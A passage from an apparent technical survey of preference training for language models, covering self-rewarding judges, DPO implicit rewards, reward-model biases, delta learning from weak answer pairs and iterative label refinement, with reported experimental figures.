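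Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues, also trains the model's judging. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model evaluates its own judgments, which improves their agreement. Because the same model does all the judging, a bias that affects its scores for answers can also affect its scores for judgments. That paper's own method has the model judge mathematical solutions step by step, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics.

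A judge can pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a judging prompt of this kind, with instructions to ignore the answers' length and order. Garg and colleagues avoided direct comparisons because models often favour an answer for its position. For their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the verdicts differed. A developer can do the same when labelling pairs, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

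### The probability of "yes"

Whole-number scores produce many ties. Garg and colleagues instead describe the task, show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct or suitable, and read off how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the first word of the reply. The score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

In an example of Implicit Preference Optimization, the task is to write a Python function for the Fibonacci numbers. A correct function scores 0.67, and a version with an extra line that returns the wrong value for the second number scores 0.35. The method uses different questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. With questions meant for other categories, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics pairs fell from 56% to 21%.

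On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the same model picked the better answer 78% of the time with this method and 50% of the time with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 78% and 17%. The 17% is lower than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing because the judge often gave both answers the same score, which counted as a failure. Yuan and colleagues discard ties in training, so a coarse score leaves them with fewer pairs rather than wrong labels.

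Garg and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one round on 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. They report that its average score on five tests rose from 53.50 to 54.35, but the five scores listed for the starting model average 50.81, so the gain was larger than they state. Training on pairs from the five-point prompt gave an average of 48.02, and training on pairs from a separate reward model gave 53.10. The experiment used 500 questions per test and a single run, so the lead over the reward model's pairs could easily be due to chance.

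### Implicit rewards after a first DPO run

A model that has been through DPO already contains a score. Its implicit reward is high for the kinds of answers that its preference pairs favoured. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this to rank new answers. (They are a different group from the developers of SPIN.) Their method, DICE, scores an answer by

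$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where π<sub>*t*</sub> is the current model, π<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the model before it, and |*y*| is the length of the answer in characters.

The last term is a length correction. Without it, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues searched for the α that brought this difference closest to zero. With α at 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter. Because the correction only affects which answers form a pair, they could tune it without training a model for each value.

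In each round, they also replay pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference set of the first DPO run, which make up half of the data. They call these pairs human preferences, but GPT-4 rated them. Of the five proportions they tried, half worked best.

They tested DICE on Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each round used sixteen answers per prompt and 9,600 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, with the ordinary win rate in brackets.

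| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 (10.71) | 18.20 (15.50) |
| Original pairs again, round 1 | 13.40 (11.10) | 22.29 (19.96) |
| Original pairs again, round 2 | 4.58 (5.27) | 22.50 (20.18) |
| Prompted self-judge, round 1 | 15.36 (17.81) | 20.30 (21.31) |
| Prompted self-judge, round 2 | 14.14 (17.89) | 21.80 (22.42) |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 (17.67) | 25.08 (25.77) |
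| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 (20.16) | 27.55 (30.99) |

DICE did better than having the same models score their own answers from 0 to 5, but the scoring method had no length correction and the models had no special training in judging. Chen, Liu and colleagues also tuned beta on AlpacaEval 2, which inflates the scores of all the trained models on that benchmark.

Much of the advantage came from the length correction. In the first round on Zephyr, without replay, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.32 to 18.88. Doubling the correction shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.40. Adding replay with the original correction raised the win rate only slightly, from 18.88 to 19.03.

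Chen, Liu and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's choices on 500 pairs. The implicit reward matched those choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. With only 500 pairs, the lead over the second reward model may be due to chance. But the implicit reward takes little compute and seems to rank the model's own answers at least as well as either reward model. It can't make up for a poor first DPO run, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

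Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, start with far fewer labels. Their method, SELFEE, runs DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs and then extends them to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts over three rounds. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the label follows the probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

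with the first answer chosen if this exceeds one half. The reference in this score remains the original SFT model, so the score covers everything the model has learned since SFT, whereas DICE measures only the latest round.

During training, SELFEE softens the labels that seem least certain by giving some weight to the opposite order. To find them, it approximates a model trained further in the same direction by exaggerating the difference between the current model and the reference model. This can catch labels on pairs whose two answers were ranked almost equally, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that grows with training.

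Kim and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model after SFT. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.58% to 9.03% with the labelled pairs and to 15.39% after the three rounds. The ordinary win rate rose from 4.72% to 7.68% and then 21.13%, while the average answer grew from 901 characters to 1,802 and then 2,884. The judge's bias toward longer answers explains part of the gain in the ordinary win rate, but the length-controlled rate still doubled. Kim and colleagues call the 2,000 labels human, but these too are UltraFeedback labels, which come from GPT-4. The experiment shows that a small number of GPT-4 labels can greatly raise the win rate when GPT-4 is also the judge.

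*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses implicit rewards to filter an existing preference set and to extend it. It keeps the 70% of the original pairs with the largest reward margins and fills the remaining 30% with the largest-margin pairs of the model's own answers. The score for the third round combines the changes from the last two rounds, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, to smooth out any one model's quirks.

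Selecting by margin removes many wrongly labelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the model still misorders, which are the ones that could correct it. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the benefit outweighed this loss for small models. With Claude 3 as judge, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, beat its SFT version 74.2% of the time on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 64.5% for repeated DPO on the original pairs. With Mistral-7B, the standard mixture did slightly worse than repeated DPO (86.9% against 89.0%). Only a much larger set did better (92.7%), with twice as many own pairs as there were pairs in the original dataset. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, selection alone raised TinyLlama's win rate from 63.0% to 65.4%, and own pairs added another 0.7 points.

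### Agreement between answers and between rounds

For questions with a short final answer, a model can rank its own solutions by self-consistency. It solves the same problem many times, and each solution's score is the share of solutions that reach the same final answer. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen answer in the pair, and one with a rare final answer becomes the rejected answer. If 12 of 16 solutions give 42 and one gives 36, a solution ending in 42 scores 0.75 and the one ending in 36 scores 0.06. The score doesn't depend on length or tone, but it requires final answers that a program can match, and it fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

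CREAM, a method by Wang and colleagues from 2025, checks agreement between rounds instead. As Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe it, CREAM measures how far the rankings of successive rounds agree, and uses this to weight ordinary DPO against DPO on the reversed pair. If *C* is the agreement, from 0 to 1, and ℓ the usual DPO loss as a function of the reward margin *m*, the loss takes the form

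$$C\,\ell(m) + (1-C)\,\ell(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when the margin *m* equals log(*C*/(1 − *C*)), where *C* is the agreement. With an agreement of 0.9, training widens the margin to about 2.2 and no further. With an agreement of 0.5, the target margin is zero, so the model learns no preference from the pair. Plain DPO has no such minimum and keeps widening the margin.

CREAM's check is useful for detecting labels that are close to random, because those tend to change from one round to the next. It can't detect a stable preference for long answers, since the models from both rounds would rank answers by length and agree perfectly. In Zhu and colleagues' stress tests, which changed only the training prompts, CREAM didn't prevent models from collapsing.

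### Sharpening what the model already favours

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to prove that self-rewarding training improves a model over many rounds. There is no judging prompt in their theory. The reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability for it, log π<sub>*t*</sub>(*y* | *x*). Putting this into the formula for the best model under a drift penalty gives

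$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Fu and colleagues place beta differently in two of their formulas, but the two are equivalent when beta is 1. Each round then squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives the first round in the table.

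| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After round 1 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| After round 2 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| After round 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

With a beta of 0.1, answer A would reach 0.996 in a single round. Researchers call this effect sharpening. The order of the answers never changes, and the process adds no information about which one is right.

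The model's accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 98% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 2% if B is correct. Suppose many prompts have these probabilities, and A is correct on 70% of them and B on the rest. Average accuracy then rises from 44% to 69% over three rounds. A benchmark would show this large improvement even though the model would almost never give the right answer on 30% of the prompts. In this example, complete sharpening raises the average as long as A is correct on more than 37.5% of the prompts. A developer could reach 70% without training by sampling many times and taking the most common answer.

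Sharpening therefore helps when a model's most probable answer is usually correct but the model doesn't give it reliably, which fits Yuan and colleagues' view that their method draws on existing knowledge. When the most probable answer is a common misconception, sharpening reinforces the error. It can also fail when the correct answer has several wordings. If B and C are two wordings of the same correct answer, their combined probability falls from 50% to less than 2%. Voting on final answers would have counted them together.

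Fu and colleagues' main theorem concerns confidence. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives its own most probable answer a probability of 1 − δ or less:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs per round and *T* the number of rounds. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, *c* is the lowest probability that the top answer has on any prompt in any round, and κ<sub>0</sub> is the average of one divided by the top answer's starting probability. Confidence is useful in practice because once an answer has more than half of the probability, a model that always picks the most probable next word will produce it. But the paper's "optimal response" is the most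 probable one, so a model that is confident in a false answer also satisfies the theorem.

The theorem also gives less support than the paper suggests for the conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, since further rounds can at most halve the bound. The term with κ<sub>0</sub> does shrink exponentially with the number of rounds, but the paper's definition of *c* covers the starting model too. κ<sub>0</sub> therefore can't exceed 1/*c*, and the shrinking term is never larger than the term that stays.

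The scores used in real methods can behave differently from log-probability. The log-probability of a text falls with every added word, so it would favour short answers, a problem the theory avoids by giving all answers the same length. SELFEE's answers, by contrast, tripled in length. Implicit rewards also measure how much a probability has changed rather than how high it is. Suppose that DPO on labelled pairs has moved the probabilities of the three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. B now has the highest implicit reward. If the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for these rewards, an ideal next round with the same beta multiplies each probability by the same factor as before and rescales, which gives 0.30, 0.51 and 0.19. DICE and SELFEE can therefore correct a model that favours the wrong answer if the original labels shifted probability towards the right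 one, but they also carry forward any length preference in those labels.

### How accurate the scores have to be

Zhu and colleagues measured what happens as a model's scores for its own answers become less accurate. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether its own answers to safety prompts were acceptable and counted how often its verdict matched GPT-5's, a rate they call self-reward fidelity. Initially, fidelity was 84.8%, and GPT-5 accepted 89.9% of the answers. They then deliberately flipped some of the labels and ran three rounds of self-rewarding training.

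| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in accepted answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A control experiment separated the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by the loop. It started from the same first update but froze the judge while the model kept training. With agreement at 72.1%, the model lost only about half a point in the first update. Over the next two rounds it lost another 12.8 points when it was its own judge, and 0.1 with the frozen judge. Nearly all the damage came from the judge getting worse along with the model.

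This also matters for Fu and colleagues' claim that repetition protects against collapse, because a model can become more confident in every round while its answers get worse, and their theorem doesn't distinguish this from improvement. Zhu and colleagues found that the risky range for a judge depends on the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general minimum. In Xia and colleagues' summarization experiment, a judge with 63% agreement was still useful when a fifth of the labels came from the target source. A practical step for developers is to check self-scores against an outside judge in every round, using the current model's answers.

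### Separate reward models and the biases of judges

A separate reward model avoids this feedback because it stays fixed while the language model trains, but it has biases of its own. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model scored the longer answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference means a 50.4% chance that the longer answer is better. If these were the highest- and lowest-scored answers to a prompt, the DPO pair would mark the longer one as preferred without recording how close the scores were.

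Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to rank five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and ran one round of DPO on about 60,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was again the judge.

| Scores from | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 26.09 | 32.06 | 1,968 |
| 2B reward model | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 |
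| The same, with bias-related neurons neutralised | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 |
| 70B reward model | 40.63 | 49.61 | 2,201 |

One way to neutralise a bias is to find the neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and hold them at their typical values. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons. With those neurons held fixed, the small reward model matched one 35 times its size, even though the large model scored 96.6% on RewardBench and the small one 89.0%. A high benchmark rank is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will label pairs best. The length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the ordinary one, so the better choice depends on how far the developer believes users share the judge's preference for longer answers.

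Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics with short and padded versions of the same correct solution. An older model scored the padded version higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, scored it so low that a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher. A developer who applies a standard length penalty without checking the direction of the bias could make this worse.

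All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and among wrong answers the models preferred the confident ones. A judge like this might well have ranked the invented-looking percentages for Southampton above the cautious answer, the opposite of SPIN's label. The models also tended to favor answers the user had suggested. On questions they could otherwise get right, they preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

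Fein and colleagues found a weaker sensitivity to the style of particular language models. They measured how typical each answer was of one model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher. Such a bias can decide the label when a pair compares answers from two different models. When both answers come from the same model, neither has an advantage from its source, but the bias can still favour the one more typical of that model, which works like sharpening.

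## Pairs of weak answers: when the difference is enough

Delta learning pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and the delta is the difference in quality between the two answers. Neither model has to be strong, and Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such a pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than either of them.

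They state the hypothesis in terms of utility, which can be any measure of how good an answer is. For a given model, it says, there are natural pairs whose chosen answer has the higher utility and which meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair takes the model beyond the utility of the chosen answer.

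The claim is only that such pairs exist. Two answers can differ in quality and still make a useless pair, and Geng and colleagues found some pairs that made their model worse.

### Why the chosen answer need not be a ceiling

In SPIN, the dataset limits how good the model can become. The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the ideal result of DPO shows why this limit doesn't apply to every kind of pair. Suppose the model in training, the student, answers a question correctly 80% of the time. The model that writes the chosen answers is right 70% of the time, and the one that writes the rejected answers 60%. With beta at 1, an ideal round multiplies the student's probability for each answer by how often it appears as chosen, divided by how often it appears as rejected:

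$$\text{right: } 0.8\times\frac{0.7}{0.6}=0.933,\qquad \text{wrong: } 0.2\times\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.15$$

After rescaling, the student is right 86% of the time, more often than either source. If the student had written the rejected answers, as in SPIN, its accuracy would have fallen to 70% by the same calculation. The accuracy of the chosen answers limits the student's accuracy only when the rejected answers come from the student.

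Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers, but they illustrate this with the SPIN-like case. In their test of that case, the student wrote the rejected answers during training, and DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the chosen answers.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers, and a fixed vector θ* determines its true label, 0 or 1. The student and two teachers are other vectors that assign labels in the same way. Their accuracy depends only on their angle to θ*. A vector at 36 degrees is right 80% of the time, and one at 90 degrees is right half the time.

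For each input, the better teacher's label is chosen and the worse teacher's is rejected. When the teachers agree, the two labels are identical and the pair has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where θ<sub>*c*</sub> is the better teacher and θ<sub>*r*</sub> the worse one. The better teacher lies closer to θ*, so this difference points partly towards θ* however bad both teachers are. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. A small step improves the student if

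$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

Here α<sub>*c*</sub>, α<sub>*r*</sub> and α<sub>0</sub> are the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with θ*. After the student is scaled to length one, *e*<sub>0</sub> is its component orthogonal to θ*, and *e*<sub>*v*</sub> is the component of *v* orthogonal to θ*. The right-hand side is large when the teachers' errors resemble the student's. Random errors in many dimensions are almost unrelated, so the right-hand side is then close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers improve the student once *d* exceeds 2,000.

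But the improvement can be tiny. If the errors in this example are completely unrelated, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. Further training in the same direction eventually lowers it to 57%, below both teachers, because most of *v* is error. The gain is much smaller than in the earlier example because each teacher is always wrong about the same inputs, whereas the earlier sources made their mistakes at random. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model. The proof shows how a weak pair can point in a useful direction, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain.

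### Three headings over two

In the clearest test of the hypothesis, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which has little to do with quality. They took prompts from an SFT dataset, added a request for bold sections, had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of them, and used a program to check the counts. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

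| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average, as one would expect. DPO on the same answers, paired with answers that had two, raised it to 81.1. In the paper's example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold, and its answer to a question about graph theory is unreadable. Reversing the pairs almost eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers changed little, so the difference between the answers caused the effect. (SFT on nine headings also overshot. The figures are averages, so a few answers with runaway bolding could explain that.)

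A simple model shows how one extra heading can have this effect. Suppose training can only multiply the student's probability of giving an answer with *n* headings by e<sup>λ*n*</sup> and rescale. If the preferred answer in a pair has three headings and the rejected one has two, the reward margin is β × λ × (3 − 2), or βλ. The loss keeps falling as λ grows and depends only on the difference of one heading, so a pair with 50 headings over 49 would give the same loss. If the number of headings initially follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with an average of 5.9, a λ of 2.6 raises the average to 79.

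Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not change the probability of an answer that appears in no pair. This describes a real network poorly. In the headings test, no training answer had more than three headings, yet training also affected answers with many, because a network uses the same parameters for all its answers.

DPO can therefore push a model beyond the chosen answers in any way that they consistently differ from the rejected ones. This is useful when the difference is correct arithmetic. But if the larger model that wrote the chosen answers also uses more bold text, DPO increases that too, and nothing in the loss limits it to a sensible amount.

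### Weak answers and benchmark scores

To test the hypothesis on ordinary quality, Geng and colleagues first removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left models such as Vicuna-33B and Llama 2. They then trained two newer Llama models on the remaining answers and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

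| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the larger model's score by almost eight points, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised it by 0.6. Although the answers were weak, the preference labels were reliable because GPT-4 had scored the answers.

The next experiment used no judge. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference order reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could easily be noise, and the score on one reasoning test fell by 1.3 points. The 1.1-point gap between the two orders is better evidence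 that the direction of the label mattered. The 8B model never saw an answer better than its own, so any gain came from the contrast between the two answers in each pair.

### An 8B model without a strong judge

Geng and colleagues then used the method to replace the expensive preference data for Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3. For the original data, strong models answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took all the chosen answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from the next smaller one in the same family. With a 3B model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

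The table shows the average of eleven benchmarks and the score on GSM8K.

| Pairs | Chosen model's average | Student's average after DPO | Chosen model on GSM8K | Student on GSM8K after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
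| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The best weak pairs performed about as well as the original data. Their lead of 0.4 means little, because the developers of both models picked the best of several random seeds. The recipe also raised the average of another open model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it was trained on its original preference data.

The chosen answers came from models that were weaker than the student on average, but not on every test. On MATH, a test of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the student started at 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 may be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K gives clearer evidence that weaker answers can help, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost ten points below the student and its answers still raised the student's score by nearly four. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the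 student went from 71.3 to 78.6 with chosen answers from a model that scored 64.0.

Ordering the answers by model size agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences, the student's average was 62.9 instead of 63.4, so the disagreements did no visible harm. Looking through the pairs, they found that in some only the larger model was right, while in others it gave more detail or showed its working where the smaller model gave a bare answer. The rejected answers were slightly longer on average, so the usual bias towards long answers doesn't explain the gains. They were longer perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

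The recipe's loss divides each answer's log-probabilities by the answer's length and uses a beta of 5 or 10, far above the usual range. Training on part of the 264,806 pairs tended to work slightly better than training on all of them, which fits the early stopping point in the proof.

The results on safety were worse. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the starting model averaged 90.1. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered the average to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the original Tülu 3 pairs. Geng and colleagues suggest that the labels were wrong for safety, because Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on pairs that preferred its responses still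 lowered the average to 82.0. The prompts, which all these datasets share, may be part of the cause.

### The quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7.

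| Varying the rejected answer | Win rate | Varying the chosen answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 36.5 | Best over worst | 36.5 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | High over worst | 30.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | Medium over worst | 26.7 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | Low over worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen answer also widens its gap to a fixed rejected answer, so the right-hand columns can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of difference. Pan and colleagues therefore ran another test, keeping the chosen answers and replacing only the rejected ones. Widening the reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0, and with another set, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly the same raised the win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another.

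This conflicts with delta learning less than it seems to, because Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping once it is large enough. They made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's average score rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past that level, widening them further would have done little.

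The two papers disagree about how much it helps to improve the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit once these were as good as the student's own. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, moving from low-quality chosen answers to the best ones added almost eleven points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one each on GSM8K and IFEval, and Geng and colleagues average over many tests like those last two. For each model that supplied chosen answers, they also report the result with whichever source of rejected answers worked best. A developer who wants more appealing chat answers therefore has more reason to improve the chosen answers than one who wants better arithmetic.

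Very weak pairs gave mixed results. Averaged over Pan and colleagues' five tests, the starting model scored 54.5. Training on pairs with a low-tier answer chosen over a worst-tier one raised this to 59.8 with about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, but lowered it to 53.5 with about 4,600 Open Assistant prompts, mainly because IFEval fell by almost eight points. The tiers rank the answers against each other, not against the student's, so these results don't show how far below the student an answer can be and still help. Geng and colleagues' results suggest there is a limit. Training on chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was much weaker than the student, improved the student less than the size of the gap would predict.

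Pairs can also fail when both answers are good. Training a student on pairs that ranked Qwen 2.5 72B's answers above those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. The paired answers differed little in quality, both were much better than the student's own, and the student became less likely to produce either. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour.

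### When the order is unreliable

In these experiments the answers were weak, but the better answer in each pair was mostly ranked higher. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied weak answers whose ranking was also unreliable. A small model wrote the example answers for a larger model's SFT. A classifier built on the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model trained on these comparisons with DPO.

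DPO brought little or no improvement over SFT in mathematics, database queries or safe instruction following. When Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K, using only the 15% of comparisons in which the classifier was most confident gave an accuracy of 35.9% after one round and 34.1% after four. Using all the comparisons gave about 32% after one round.

When an oracle that knew the correct answers made the comparisons, DPO improved the same starting model, and smaller betas worked better. When the classifier made the comparisons, small betas made the model worse, and only large ones helped, slightly. A large beta limits the damage from wrong labels but also prevents the model from correcting mistakes it learned in SFT.

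The word "weak" means different things in the two papers. Geng and colleagues' pairs had poor answers, but ranking them by GPT-4's judgment or by model size usually gave the right order. Ye and colleagues relied entirely on a poor judge to order their pairs. That judge's errors were probably also of the most harmful kind, because the judge and the example answers were both based on the same small model. The judge may therefore have missed exactly the mistakes that the student had learned from those examples, and in the logistic-regression proof, errors shared with the student can cancel the benefit of the difference.

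DPO variants that allow for random label errors did little better, and the best was at 35.3% after four rounds. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the errors being systematic rather than random. Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the SFT dataset. Each round has five steps.

1. The developer splits the dataset in half and trains one model with SFT on each half.
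2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. The judge compares each new answer with the one in the dataset.
4. New answers that win replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with those the judge is most confident about.
5. The original pretrained model goes through SFT on the revised dataset.

Splitting the dataset matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in examples it has trained on. If the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, the dataset should improve. On the same GSM8K task, accuracy reached 38.5% after three rounds and 37.9% after four. Replacing answers without comparing them made the model worse, so even the poor judge's comparisons helped. A wrong comparison leaves one bad example in the dataset, whereas DPO can extrapolate from the same mistake, as it did with the headings.

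Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people who had only one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One of them explained a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest "that is not accounted for with maps". Another person replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Label refinement improved the model more than DPO did over two rounds, but DPO helped at first. Ye and colleagues think people could still compare answers fairly easily in a hurry. This again suggests that DPO can work with poor example answers if the comparisons are good.

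### Reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025) turned to delta learning when imitation stopped working. Its reasoning model had already been through SFT on more than two million examples, and further SFT on solutions from Qwen 3 32B made it worse. The developers instead used those solutions as the chosen answers and took the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B to widen the quality gap. The dataset had 200,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, science and safety. They filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because mistakes there might provide a useful contrast.

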